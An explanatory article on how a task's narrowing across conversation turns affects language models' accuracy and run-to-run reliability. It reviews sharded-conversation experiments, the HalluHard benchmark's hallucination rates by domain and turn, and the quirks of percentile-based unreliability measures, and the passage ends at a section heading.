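# Task narrowing within a conversation and its effect on the reliability of language models

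## What does it mean for a conversation to narrow, and how is reliability measured?

A language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. Chat products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on language models. The user types a message and the model writes a reply, which together make up one turn.

Few people finish a sizeable piece of work in one turn. They start with a broad or vague request, read the answer, and then ask for something smaller, add details they had left out, or change their minds. The task narrows as the conversation goes on. Some experiments find that later answers are better than early ones, while others find that they are much worse, sometimes in the same field of work. These findings are hard to reconcile partly because "narrowing" covers at least three different things, and "reliable" can mean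 either "usually right" or "about equally good every time".

### What the model reads

A chat model has no record of a conversation apart from the text of it. When the user sends a message, the software around the model puts together a transcript of everything so far, and the model computes its reply from that transcript. Handa and Azad (2026), in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, write the input at turn t as

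H_t = (u₁, a₁, …, a_{t−1}, u_t)

where each u is a user message and each a is a reply. The model's own earlier answers are in there, on the same footing as everything else it has to read.

Anthropic's documentation page *Using the Messages API* describes the same arrangement for programmers who build on Claude. The interface is stateless by default, so the programmer sends the full history with every request. A feature now in beta lets Anthropic's servers store the history between requests, but the model still works from the same transcript. A programmer can also write Claude's earlier replies by hand.

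Suppose the user said at turn 2 that a shop closes on Mondays, and the model assumed at turn 3 that appointments last half an hour. The transcript labels who wrote each statement, but nothing marks the closing day as settled and the appointment length as a guess, so the model has to work that out again at every turn. An application can keep a separate list of decisions and insert it into the conversation, but the model reads that list as more text.

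Earlier replies affect later ones. In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) took 2,973 finished test conversations, kept the user's messages, replaced every reply except the last with the word "Acknowledged", and had the same model write its final answer again. The average score rose by only 0.027 on a 0-to-1 scale. But the researchers also picked 237 conversations in which the model had done clearly worse than it did with all the information in one message, and blanked one reply at a time. Of these conversations, 63.7% had at least one reply whose removal improved the final score, though most replies made no difference. Some of the improvement must be luck, since a second try at a bad answer sometimes succeeds anyway. On one model, Qwen3-14B, they compared the edited conversations with plain reruns, and the edited ones still did better.

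### Three ways for a task to narrow

Take the owner of a hair salon who wants a program for booking appointments.

The owner might ask for the whole program at turn 1 and then, at turn 5, ask the model to fix the one function that checks whether two appointments overlap. The later request should succeed more often because it asks for less. If a program has twenty parts and the model gets each one right 98% of the time, independently of the others, the whole program works about 67% of the time, while a request for any single part succeeds 98% of the time. A study that compares success at the two turns without adjusting for the size of the request will therefore find an improvement even if the model is no better at turn 5 than it was at turn 1.

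Alternatively, the owner might open with "I need a booking program" and supply the rest over the next few messages: there are three stylists, appointments last 45 minutes, nobody can book a Monday. This is filling in, where the task stays the same and only its description grows. Each detail rules out some wrong guesses, and by the last message the model has every fact that a fully specified prompt (a single message with all the details) would have contained. In tests, the final answer is often worse than the answer to that prompt, even though it should be about as good. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026), one of several studies to find a large gap, reports a fall from 92.7% to 48.5% for GPT-5.2.

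Revision differs from pure filling in, where everything the user has said remains true to the end. Suppose the owner says at turn 2 that clients pay a deposit, and at turn 6 drops the deposit. There are now fewer active requirements, meaning those that still hold, than requirements in the transcript. There is a decent case that revision should help too, since people often revise after noticing something wrong with a draft, and the revision can then include information that no opening message would have contained. But the old sentence about deposits stays in the transcript, and so does any code written to collect them.

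The distinction between filling in and revision is less clear for the model than for the user. Suppose the owner never mentioned the length of an appointment and the model assumed 30 minutes. If the owner then says "appointments last 45 minutes", the owner is adding a new detail, but the existing code has to change just as it would if the owner had first said 30.

Earlier work classified conversations differently. *MT-Eval* (2024), a test of multi-turn ability, used the categories recollection, follow-up, refinement and expansion. None is specifically for cases where the user withdraws a requirement. The survey *Beyond Single-Turn* (2025) comes closer by separating tasks with clear, explicit instructions from more open-ended exchanges, where the user's intention may be unclear at first, partly specified, or changing during the dialogue. But the open-ended category still includes both filling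 in missing details and revising earlier ones.

### Tasks that split into turns and tasks that do not

How much narrowing matters also depends on the task. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, call a conversation episodic if it breaks into subtasks that a tester could grade one at a time. If the salon owner asks for a price list, then a welcome message, then a page of directions, each reply can be right or wrong regardless of the others.

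One of their arithmetic problems shows the opposite case. Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour and wants 60, so the answer is three hours. The last detail is that 2 snowballs melt every 15 minutes, which means Jay gains only 12 an hour and needs five hours. A model that answered "three hours" one turn earlier has to discard that answer entirely. Much of programming is like this. If the salon owner mentions late on that clients can book a weekly series, the change affects how the program stores appointments, the overlap check and the cancellation rules.

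Laban and colleagues tested whether the difference matters by giving two models a ten-sentence German document to translate, either all at once or two sentences per turn. They scored the results with BLEU, which counts word sequences shared with a reference translation. GPT-4o scored 35.9 with the whole document and 40.9 in pieces, and GPT-4o-mini scored 41.7 and 42.1. Spreading the text over turns didn't lower either model's score, presumably because the models could translate each pair of sentences as it arrived.

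From this and their other tasks, the researchers suggest that models have difficulty when a task requires new writing rather than selection, has many separate specifications, and each new detail changes the whole solution. This hypothesis is reasonable, but the translation test is weak support for it because it used two older models, one task, and a score that, as the researchers point out, misses much of what makes a document coherent. They also judge that most earlier multi-turn tests were episodic and so overstated how well models handle conversation.

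### Average, aptitude and unreliability

A model chooses its words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a good answer on one run and a bad one on the next. Testers therefore run each task several times. Laban and colleagues ran each one ten times, in an experiment that compared fully specified prompts with sharded conversations, in which the same prompt arrives one piece per turn. If the N runs of a task have scores S₁ to S_N, each between 0 and 100, their three measures are:

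- Average performance: P = (S₁ + S₂ + … + S_N) / N
- Aptitude: A = percentile₉₀(S)
- Unreliability: U = percentile₉₀(S) − percentile₁₀(S)

Aptitude estimates how well the model does in a good run, and unreliability is the gap between a good run and a bad one. Both are calculated for each task and then averaged over tasks.

A conversation may contain several answers, so a tester also has to decide which one to score. In the later conference version of the paper, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) state that they count the best attempt at any turn. This favours the multi-turn setting, where the model can have many attempts instead of one. It is also more generous than ordinary use, since the salon owner may have no way of knowing which of five versions was correct. Li and colleagues score only the final answer, so results from the two methods are not directly comparable.

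In the single-message setting, every run uses the same prompt. In a sharded conversation, a second language model plays the user and rewords each detail, so the wording can differ between runs. Handa and Azad, who use a similar simulator, found 11 different wordings of one clue in 15 conversations. Some of the spread in multi-turn scores may therefore come from the simulated user rather than the model under test.

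The measures behave oddly on tasks that a model can only pass or fail. Four of the six main tasks in the original experiment are of this kind (writing code, querying databases, calling software functions and solving arithmetic problems), with 100 for a pass and 0 for a failure. With ten runs, the 10th percentile falls between two runs, and a rule has to fill the gap. The formulas name no rule. Handa and Azad, who took over both measures, interpolate linearly, which is also the default in NumPy, the standard numerical library for the Python programming language. It sorts the scores from lowest to highest and finds the q-th percentile at position

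(q/100) × (N − 1) + 1

When the scores from ten runs are ranked from lowest to highest, the 10th percentile is at position 1.9, nine tenths of the way from the lowest score to the second lowest. The 90th percentile is at position 9.1, one tenth of the way from the second highest score to the highest.

Suppose the model passes nine runs and fails one. The 10th percentile is nine tenths of the way from the lowest score, 0, to the second lowest, 100, so it is 90. The 90th percentile is 100, so unreliability is 10. If the model fails two of the ten runs instead, the two lowest scores are both 0, the 10th percentile drops to 0, and unreliability rises to 100.

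| Passes in ten runs | Average | 10th percentile | Aptitude (90th percentile) | Unreliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 9 | 90 | 90 | 100 | 10 |
| 8 | 80 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 5 | 50 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The value of 10 for nine passes depends on linear interpolation, and would be 100 under another of NumPy's rules. For eight passes, the value is 100 under all of NumPy's rules.

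So on a single pass/fail task, unreliability takes only three values, and it is the same for any number of passes from two to eight. Aptitude is just as coarse a measure. If a model goes from ten passes to two, it has lost most of its usefulness, yet its aptitude is still 100 and the whole loss appears as unreliability. At the bottom of the table, a model that fails every time has an unreliability of 0 because its results are perfectly consistent.

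Averaging over many tasks smooths out the jumps, but unreliability still depends on the average score. If every run passes independently with the same probability, expected unreliability is about 12 at a pass rate of 95%, 30 at 90% and 65 at 80%. If a model's pass rate fell from 95% to 80% on every task, its unreliability would rise more than fivefold solely because of the loss of accuracy.

The same average score can come with different levels of aptitude and unreliability. Laban and colleagues give an example with ten tasks and an average of 60. If the model always passes six tasks and always fails four, aptitude is 60 and unreliability is 0. If it passes six or seven runs in ten on nine of the tasks and fails every run on the tenth, aptitude and unreliability are both 90. On pass/fail tasks, unreliability mostly measures the share of tasks with mixed results.

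The reliability measure is more informative when answers can earn partial credit. Handa and Azad ran each question five times and scored the answers by how many words they shared with the correct one. When the models could consult retrieved documents, Gemma-4-31B averaged 44.3 on full questions and 43.6 when the details came turn by turn, but its unreliability rose from 7.6 to 15.0 because its good runs got better and its bad runs got worse. Without documents, the average for the ten models together fell from 23.0 to 19.0, while unreliability stayed at about 16.

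Pass/fail tasks allow a simpler measure that doesn't use percentiles. *CliniCARE-Bench* (2026), a test of medical reasoning over patient records, reports both pass^k, the share of cases a model gets right on all k attempts, and pass@k, the share it gets right at least once. The difference between them is the share of cases with mixed results. In *FinancialAuditBench* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 passed 69% of single runs. It passed all eight runs on 44% of tasks and at least one on 87%, so the outcome depended on the run for 43% of tasks. GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 each passed 29% of single runs in the same test, but GLM-5.2 passed all eight runs on 16% of tasks and Kimi K3 on almost none.

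## In which domains do later answers get better, and in which do they get worse?

In *HALLUHARD* (2026), Fan, Delsad and colleagues found that language models' hallucinations became more common from turn to turn in law, scientific research and medicine, and less common in programming. A hallucination is a stated fact, citation or program function that no source or software library supports. The researchers asked the models questions in these four domains, followed each with two more questions, and counted the hallucinations in the replies.

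One team tested all four domains with the same models and the same method of producing follow-up questions, so differences between laboratories can't explain the contrast between domains. The scoring might explain it, because the team used a different test for the programming answers than for the rest. The changes in the questions as the conversations went on might also explain it.

### Questions and follow-ups

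HalluHard has 950 opening questions, called seeds, with 250 each on legal cases, research questions and medical guidelines, and 200 on coding. Most of the legal ones come from an earlier study of AI tools for legal research, and a language model wrote another 50 in the style of past California bar exams. In one of them, a mechanic is on trial for assaulting a nurse, and a witness would testify that the mechanic said the night before that he was going to visit his mother a thousand miles away. The model being tested has to say whether a court would admit the testimony.

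The research questions come from the abstracts of papers published up to 2023, half with 5 to 30 citations and half with more than 1,000. The medical questions resemble written exam questions and come from published clinical guidelines. The researchers chose older papers and guidelines so that the material was probably in the models' training data. The coding questions cover Python, R, Scala and Elixir.

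After the model under test answers a seed, a second language model plays the user. It reads the conversation so far and writes a follow-up question, which the first model answers. This happens twice, so each conversation has three turns. Every question comes with an instruction to cite sources at the point of use.

These conversations, unlike the sharded ones of Laban and colleagues, are close to episodic, and the simulated user doesn't withdraw anything. Spreading an episodic task over several turns did no harm in the translation test, so a rise in errors here needs an explanation other than the difficulty of assembling one answer from scattered details.

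### How the judging works

In the three citation domains, a language model first extracts claims from each reply, where a claim is a statement together with the source cited for it. An automatic judge then searches the web for evidence in up to five rounds. It opens full pages and PDFs where necessary and keeps the most relevant passages, about 1,500 words at most. It then decides whether the source exists as cited and whether the source supports the statement. A claim that fails on either count is a hallucination, and the rate is

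H = hallucinated claims / verifiable claims

Coding needed another method, because a program often defines its own functions. A web search for one of those would find nothing, and the judge would wrongly conclude that the model had made it up. Fan and colleagues therefore had GPT-5-mini, with web search, read each response as a whole and look for commands that install nonexistent packages, imports of things that don't exist, and calls to nonexistent functions or with invented arguments. Their example of a bad call is `pandas.read_jsonl`, which looks plausible, but pandas, a Python library for handling data, has no function of that name. One such error is enough to flag the response:

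H = flagged responses / all responses

To check the judge, two postgraduate students spent about ten hours on ten responses to research questions, which contained about 120 claims. They agreed on 93.5% of references and 92.5% of content decisions (whether the source supported the statement). The automatic judge matched their consensus on 97.0% of references and 87.9% of content decisions. SAFE, an older checker that reads only search snippets, scored 81.8% on content decisions, which were the harder of the two. In a separate check of 100 legal claims, a human annotator agreed with the judge on 94% of references and 86% of content decisions.

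The agreement is good, but the samples are small. Fan and colleagues report no such check for the coding judge, and the falling trend depends on that judge alone.

The judge is also strict. It rejected a real physics-education article because the model gave its last page as 644 instead of the 645 listed in the records. For legal claims, the instructions require a source to support every part of a description, so a mostly accurate summary with one unsupported detail fails. A hallucination rate of 80% therefore means that 80% of claims had at least one error or unsupported detail, not that 80% were invented.

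### Rates by domain

To save money, the researchers used 100 seeds in each citation domain and checked up to five randomly chosen claims per reply. That gives at most 1,500 claims per model and domain. In coding they used all 200 seeds, which gives 600 responses. The models date from August to December 2025. These are the rates for some of them without web search, averaged over the three turns:

| Model | Law (% of claims) | Research (% of claims) | Medicine (% of claims) | Coding (% of responses) |
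|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 77.3 | 96.9 | 95.3 | 71.0 |
| GPT-5 | 52.8 | 91.1 | 92.8 | 50.3 |
| GPT-5.2-thinking | 33.5 | 75.3 | 74.0 | 32.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 67.1 | 92.9 | 95.7 | 62.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8 | 84.0 | 85.6 | 25.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46.0 | 84.1 | 85.9 | 31.7 |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 55.7 | 88.6 | 88.1 | 74.6 |
| Kimi K2 (thinking) | 70.0 | 93.5 | 95.0 | 61.8 |

Larger and newer models within a family hallucinate less, and web search cuts Claude Opus 4.5's average hallucination rate from 60.0% to 30.2%. Letting a model reason before it answers has mixed effects. Reasoning at the default level lowered GPT-5.2's rate in law from 46.4% to 33.5%, but DeepSeek's reasoning model did about as badly as its ordinary one. More reasoning didn't reliably help either. GPT-5.2's legal rate was 28.8% at low effort, 33.5% at medium and 25.7% at high, while Claude Opus 4.5 stayed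 at about 45% throughout.

The last column, coding, is not comparable with the others because it counts responses with at least one error, while the others count individual claims that fail. If Claude Opus 4.5's legal claims fail independently 44.8% of the time, a reply with five claims would contain at least one bad claim about 95% of the time. That 95% is the figure to compare with the model's 25.7% in coding. The overall averages that Fan and colleagues use to rank the models mix the two units.

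A similar problem affects another of their conclusions. For Claude Opus 4.5 on research questions, 38.6% of claims had a bad reference and 83.9% had content that the source didn't support, and the researchers conclude that content failures are far more common. But the published judging instructions for law mark content as unsupported whenever the reference fails, and the researchers describe the instructions for research questions as similar. If the same rule applies there, the 83.9% includes the 38.6%, and only about 45% of claims cited a real source and misdescribed it. Content failures would still be more common than bad references, but only by about 45% to 39%.

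### The trend over three turns

Fan and colleagues show hallucination rates by turn only in charts, and the project's web page, HalluHard's *Hallucination Benchmark Leaderboard*, describes the trends without numbers. The charts show rates generally rising in law, research and medicine and falling in coding. The Decoder's news report on the study, *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often*, reproduces a chart and, according to its caption, the rate increases with each additional turn for all the models tested.

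The direction of the change is better established than its size. At each turn, a model has at most 500 claims in a citation domain and 200 responses in coding. With 200 responses, a measured rate of 50% has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points, so a small fall for any one model could be chance. Agreement between models is more convincing than any one model's trend, but it is not fully independent evidence, because every model started from the same seeds and faced the same kind of simulated user.

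The researchers explain the rise by self-conditioning, the tendency of a model to make more errors when its own earlier errors are in the text it reads. Up to a fifth of a model's wrong references from the first turn came back later. For coding, they argue instead that a narrower problem gives the model fewer chances to invent things, since the coding conversations started broad ("build X") and then moved on to requests such as "fix this function" or "why is this query slow".

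This is plausible, but it comes from reading the conversations and was not tested. A test would have to vary the size of the request separately from the turn number, for example by asking for the same small repair at turn 1 in some conversations and at turn 3 in others.

Execution feedback (error messages and test results from running the code) cannot explain why the later coding replies in HalluHard looked better. The procedure only passes questions and replies back and forth, and no one runs the code. A simulated user could write that a query is slow, but it would be making that up.

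### How much could shorter code explain?

A smaller request gives the model fewer chances to fail, as with the single function in the salon program, so the scoring alone would lower the coding rate if later requests are smaller. Suppose a response contains n calls to library functions and each call is wrong with probability e, independently of the others. The chance that the judge flags the response is

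1 − (1 − e)ⁿ

| Library calls in the response | Flagged if 3% of calls are wrong | Flagged if 6% of calls are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 14% | 27% |
| 10 | 26% | 46% |
| 20 | 46% | 71% |

If a model gets 3% of calls wrong, a program with 20 calls fails 46% of the time and a repair with 5 calls fails 14% of the time. The measured hallucination rate would drop by more than two thirds even though the model gets each call right just as often. The rate would fall even if the model got worse. If its error rate doubled to 6% by the time the user asked for the repair, the judge would flag 27% of the repairs, compared with 46% of the original programs.

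The 3% error rate per library call is an assumption, though a reasonable one. Claude Opus 4.5 had 25.7% of its coding responses flagged, which works out to about 3% per call if those responses averaged ten calls.

The improvement helps users in one sense, because a short reply is more likely to be free of errors. But a user might get an equally good reply by asking for the same small repair in a new conversation.

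Fan and colleagues don't report how many library calls the replies contained at each turn, so how much of the actual fall comes from length is unknown. The effect of length may be smaller than the table suggests, for two reasons. Later replies may not be short, since models often reprint a whole program after changing one function. Errors also tend to cluster. A model that invents a library will probably call several of its functions, so twenty calls aren't twenty independent chances to fail. If all the calls in a reply were right or wrong together, length would make no difference.

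The choice of seed questions may be another reason for the high hallucination rate at turn 1. The one coding seed that the paper prints is a request for five Scala libraries that implement a gossip protocol, a technique by which the machines in a cluster pass information to one another. The model has to name libraries rather than build something, in a specialised area of a less common language, and one invented name is enough to fail. The researchers took this way of constructing questions from an earlier study of how often models make up software packages. If many of the seeds are like this, the first turn contains questions well suited to producing hallucinations, while the second and third contain whatever a simulated user happened to ask next, and some of the fall in the rate would come from that difference.

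However, the charts may understate how steeply the rates fall in coding, because the published instructions for the coding judge contain only one reply. If a reply at turn 3 calls a helper function that the model wrote at turn 1, the judge doesn't have the definition and may treat the function as invented. That would raise the measured rates at later turns.

Anyone with the conversations could settle much of this by counting errors per library call at each turn. According to The Decoder, the benchmark and its code are on GitHub.

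### Do later questions ask for rarer facts?

Length can't explain the rise in the citation domains in the same way, because the researchers scored each claim separately and checked at most five per reply. A weaker version of the effect would still raise the rate per claim if later questions draw out more detailed claims, because a claim with three details has three chances to contain an unsupported one.

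A second possibility is that narrowing moves legal conversations towards rarer facts and coding conversations towards more common ones. This is an inference from the results, and Fan and colleagues do not propose it as an explanation of the trends. Any textbook on evidence covers the rule in the mechanic's case, but far fewer documents answer a natural follow-up question, such as which courts have applied the rule to statements about travel plans. In programming, a conversation that starts with Scala libraries for gossip protocols may move on to reading a configuration file or handling an empty list, which involves functions that appear in a great many programs.

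At least in law, the instructions to the simulated user also call for a question that is "specific and focused on legal precedents, cases, or principles" rather than a generic one. A seed question from a bar exam can often be answered from general principles, while a follow-up about precedents requires the names and holdings of particular cases, so this instruction may partly explain the rise.

A separate experiment in the same paper supports one part of the idea. Fan and colleagues wrote 350 short questions in seven groups of 50. Two groups asked about real but obscure items, either works by little-known artists in local galleries or research papers with fewer than 50 citations. Two more used the same templates to ask about artworks and papers that don't exist, for example who wrote a paper with an invented title. The other three asked about extremely obscure or invented facts in geography,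 history and science.

Models mostly declined to answer when the item was invented and more often gave a false answer when it was real but obscure. The researchers hypothesize that an obscure item leaves some traces in the training data, enough to give a guess a chance of being right, while an invented one leaves none. They also found that GPT-5.2 declined more often with reasoning than without it, particularly on the obscure items.

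So models tend to guess on the kinds of questions that a narrowing legal conversation might lead to. But the experiment compares obscure facts with nonexistent ones, and testing the rarer-facts explanation would require comparing obscure facts with well-known ones.

The results by programming language come closer to that. There is far more public code in Python than in Elixir or Scala, and GPT-5 hallucinated in 28.7% of its Python responses, against 47.3% in R, 62.0% in Elixir and 63.3% in Scala. Fan and colleagues state that all models did best in Python, but Python had the lowest rate in only 15 of their 17 configurations. GPT-5.2-thinking had a slightly lower rate in R (29.3%) than in Python (30.0%), and Gemini 3 Pro had the same rate in both. The gap between languages is smaller for stronger models. Claude Opus 4.5 hallucinated in 20.0% of its Python responses and in between 23% and 30%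 in the other languages.

This fits the idea that models invent more where they have less training data, which is also how the researchers interpret it. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the questions may not have been equally hard in each language, and the judge relies on web search. An obscure but real Elixir function is harder to find online than a Python one, so the judge's failure to find documentation could explain some of the difference.

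Errors in the coding replies show a similar pattern. Models got function calls wrong more often than package names. Fan and colleagues suggest that this is because names appear all over the internet, while the details of how a function behaves appear mainly in its documentation. They make the same argument about the titles and contents of papers.

The benchmark allows a more direct test, because half of its research seeds come from papers with over 1,000 citations and half from papers with 30 or fewer. A higher rate on the less-cited half would be good evidence that rarity matters, but the paper doesn't report the two halves separately. Even that comparison wouldn't show that questions get more obscure from turn to turn. To show that, someone would have to rate how obscure the follow-up questions are.

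One could separate the effect of rarer facts from that of self-conditioning by rewording the turn 3 question to stand alone and asking the same model in a new conversation. If the model hallucinates just as often, the question was hard and the history did no damage. If it hallucinates less, something in the earlier turns was responsible. Fan and colleagues didn't run this comparison, so the rise in hallucinations they found across turns could come from either cause or both.

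### Guessing in late 2026

The models in HalluHard are all at least about a year old, and the rarer-facts explanation applies only to models that guess when they don't know the answer. Many current models still guess, but how often they do so now varies greatly. The testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) measures this with a factual test called AA-Omniscience. The hallucination rate is the share of the questions a model failed to answer correctly on which it gave a wrong answer rather than, for example, declining. In October 2026 the firm removed questions that were public or had become too easy, added new ones and corrected others, so rates from earlier in the year aren't directly comparable.

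Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported late October rates on the revised test of 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. Three weeks later, the firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. The OpenAI and Anthropic models were run at maximum reasoning effort.

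A model that knows more doesn't necessarily guess less. GPT-6.2 Astra gave more correct answers than any other model except Claude Fable 5.2, but it guessed on well over half of the questions it couldn't answer. Gemini 4 Carbon answered 58% of questions correctly, ten percentage points more than Gemini 4 Argon, and it also guessed more often than Argon. Still, Carbon guessed on only 11% of the questions it couldn't answer, which comes to fewer than 5 wrong answers per 100 questions. A model that also knew 58% of the answers but guessed on half of the rest would give 21 wrong answers per 100.

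These are single questions, so they can't show whether current models still get worse from turn to turn, but they do suggest a comparison to test. HalluHard's judge for legal claims doesn't count an admission of uncertainty as a hallucination. So if rarer facts cause the rise, a model like Gemini 4 Argon should show little of it, because it would decline the harder follow-ups, and GPT-6.2 Astra should show considerably more.

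## Why does adding details one at a time make answers less reliable?

In HalluHard, each follow-up was a new question. Laban and colleagues ran the largest experiment on what happens when a user instead gives the details of a single task over several messages. They tested 15 models, the newest from April 2025, in more than 200,000 simulated conversations. On average, the models scored 39% lower when the details arrived one per turn than when they arrived together.

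### How the experiment works

The arithmetic problem about Jay's snowballs has five pieces when it is split up. One is the question of how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight. The other four are that he is preparing to fight his sister, that he makes 20 snowballs an hour, that he needs 60, and that 2 melt every 15 minutes. The question always comes first, so the model starts without the information needed to answer it.

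Formally, the researchers represent a prompt q by its content

I(q) = [𝓘, (c₁, …, c_m)]

where 𝓘 is the main request and each c is a detail needed for the right answer. The pieces s₁ to s_k can stand in for the prompt if they carry the same content, s₁ is the main request, and the other pieces mean the same in any order. Each piece should also contain as little as possible and stay close to the original wording.

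GPT-4o first split each prompt into pieces. The team then sent all the pieces of each prompt in one message, once in order and once shuffled, and dropped any prompt for which either version scored below 80% of the original prompt's score. Two of the researchers reviewed every remaining prompt. The final set had 90 to 120 prompts for each of six tasks: writing Python functions, writing database queries, calling software functions, solving arithmetic problems, describing a table in a sentence, and summarising about twenty documents with citations.

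In most of the conversations, GPT-4o-mini plays the user. It has all the pieces and the conversation so far, and at each turn it reveals at most one piece, reworded to fit. If the model asks how many snowballs Jay needs, the simulated user can supply that detail next. GPT-4o-mini also sorts each reply into one of seven types, such as a clarifying question, a refusal or a full answer, and any full answer goes to a grader. The conversation ends when an answer is right or the pieces run out. The model isn't told that more details are coming, and the simulated user is meant to supply details rather than comment on the answers.

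### How much the models lost

These are the average scores over all 15 models (13 for summaries), out of 100:

| Task | Original prompt | All pieces in one message | One piece per turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python functions | 72.1 | 65.6 | 50.6 |
| Database queries | 87.6 | 80.9 | 35.6 |
| Calling software functions | 90.0 | 89.5 | 50.8 |
| Arithmetic | 87.1 | 86.2 | 60.4 |
| Table descriptions | 35.5 | 35.9 | 24.2 |
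| Summaries | 21.9 | 21.0 | 14.0 |

Splitting the prompt over turns lowered the score in 87 of the 88 combinations of model and task. The exception was Cohere's Command-A model, which rose from 27.7 to 27.9 on table descriptions.

Better models lost about as much performance as weaker ones. GPT-4.1 kept 61.8% of its original performance, Gemini 2.5 Pro 64.5%, and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B 62.5%. Reasoning before answering didn't help either, since the two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, kept 64.1% and 60.8%.

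The paper's introduction describes the loss as a fall from 90% to 65%, which doesn't match its results. With the original prompts, no model averages 90 over the six tasks. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, averages 78 and falls to 47 when the details come one at a time. On the four pass/fail tasks alone, several models average more than 90 with the original prompts, but none of the 15 reaches 65 when the details are spread out. The 39% figure is better supported, because it is the average of each model's relative loss on each task.

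Aptitude, the score in a good run, fell by 16% on average (15% in a figure in the conference version of the paper by Laban and colleagues). Unreliability rose by 112%, which left a gap of about 50 points between good and bad runs of the same task. Part of this rise follows automatically from the lower scores.

The gap of about 50 points means that the tasks differ a lot, because a model that passed 60% of its runs on every task would have an unreliability of about 96. The model nearly always passes or nearly always fails some tasks. On roughly half, it can put the answer together from scattered details but often fails to, so its results vary from run to run.

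### Is the wording to blame?

Splitting a prompt into pieces changes its wording, which could lower the score by itself. The researchers checked this by putting all the pieces in one message as a bulleted list. The models kept 95.1% of their original performance on average, compared with 61% when the same pieces came one per turn, so the change in wording explains little of the loss.

The 95.1% figure is somewhat inflated because the team had already filtered out prompts that produced poor results when split into pieces. The filtering was sensible, since the point was to compare prompts containing the same information, but it means the figure doesn't measure how well models cope with rewording in general.

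In programming, the change of form matters more. The average score for Python functions falls by 6.5 points when the pieces come in one message and by 21.5 points when they come one per turn, so about 30% of the loss occurs even without a multi-turn conversation. Weaker models account for much of the single-message drop, but GPT-4.1 also falls from 96.6 to 88.7. One possible reason is that the bulleted version seems to lack the function header, which is included in the original prompts for the 45 coding problems from HumanEval, a set of basic Python exercises.

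The simulated user, GPT-4o-mini, also rewords each piece again during the conversation, which the bulleted version doesn't control for. The researchers read 200 conversations to see how often this went wrong. The simulated user revealed exactly one piece in 96% of its messages, and about 98% of the conversations were valid, so these errors are too rare to explain a 39% loss.

### What goes wrong during the conversation

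Laban and colleagues searched the saved conversations for causes and proposed four: models answer too early, rely on their earlier answers, neglect the middle of the conversation, and write replies that are too long. They did not test these causes by changing how a model behaved and measuring the result, so their figures show which conversations tend to fail but don't rule out other explanations.

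**Early answers.** A model often gives a complete answer long before it has the details. On four of the six tasks, most conversations have a full answer at the first turn. In code and arithmetic the timing varied enough to compare:

| When the model first gave a full answer | Average score |
|---|---|
| First fifth of the conversation | 30.9 |
| Second fifth | 40.5 |
| Third fifth | 51.7 |
| Fourth fifth | 60.4 |
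| Last fifth | 64.4 |

Answering early is associated with much lower scores, even though it allows more attempts and the scoring counts the best one. This is decent evidence that an early answer makes later ones worse. The researchers think the model fills the gaps with assumptions that conflict with what the user says later. The salon owner's next three messages, for example, could each contradict something in the first draft.

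Other factors could produce the same pattern, though. Models may ask questions about some problems and guess at others, and the two kinds may differ in difficulty. The table also combines code with arithmetic, perhaps in different proportions from row to row.

The stopping rule could also exaggerate the difference. A conversation ends as soon as an answer is right, so if the researchers measured progress as a share of the turns that actually took place, every conversation with a correct first answer would fall in the last fifth, however early that answer came.

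**Reliance on earlier answers.** On three of the four tasks measured, the first answer in a conversation was about as long as the answer to the original single-message prompt, and later answers got longer. Final answers were 20% to 300% longer than single-message ones. A model would produce longer answers like these if it patched its old program instead of rewriting it, for example by adding a special case for 45-minute appointments and leaving the 30-minute code in place.

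Even correct answers were longer in conversation. Correct Python functions averaged 850 characters in conversation, compared with 668 from the original prompt, and correct database queries averaged 129 characters, compared with 113. The real increase is probably larger, because the tasks that models still solve in conversation are presumably the easier ones, which should have shorter solutions.

Length is an indirect sign that the model relies on its earlier replies, and more direct tests have had mixed results. When a final turn repeated every detail, GPT-4o still did clearly worse than when it got them all in a single message, so something in the earlier turns lowered its performance. But when Li and colleagues blanked out the model's earlier replies in their own set of conversations, the average score hardly rose. The harm may occur mostly in a minority of conversations, which would also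 fit the large gap between good and bad runs.

Models neglect the middle turns of a long conversation. In the summary task, new documents arrive at each turn and the model has to cite them, so its citations show which turns it draws on. After two turns, the citations split almost evenly, with 48% to documents from turn 1 and 49% to documents from turn 2. After eight turns, 20% went to documents from the last turn and only 8% to those from turn 2 or turn 3, compared with the 12.5% per turn that an even split would give.

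The imbalance is clear, but it concerns long documents, and a summary may leave out a document for good reasons. Keeping track of a one-line detail such as "closed on Mondays" is a different task. Neglect of the middle also cannot explain losses in conversations too short to have a middle.

Models scored lower on average in conversations where they wrote longer replies. The researchers ranked each model's ten conversations on the same task by average reply length, which removes differences in difficulty. Over the six tasks, the fifth of conversations with the shortest replies averaged 40.7, and the fifth with the longest averaged 35.6. For Python functions, the scores were 55.3 and 42.5. The exception was calling software functions, where the conversations with the shortest replies scored lowest (41.5).

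The researchers suggest that long replies contain more assumptions, which the model later confuses with the user's requirements. The reasoning models wrote replies about 33% longer than the others, which the researchers offer as a possible reason why reasoning didn't help. But short replies may also be partly a result of success, because answers get longer as a conversation goes on, and a conversation that succeeds early ends before that happens.

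Reply length can't be the main cause. The models averaged about 66 over the six tasks with the original prompts, and even the conversations with the shortest replies averaged only 40.7. Scores differ much more by how early the model answers. An early answer only does harm if the model keeps using it, and the growth of later answers suggests that it may.

### Two turns are enough

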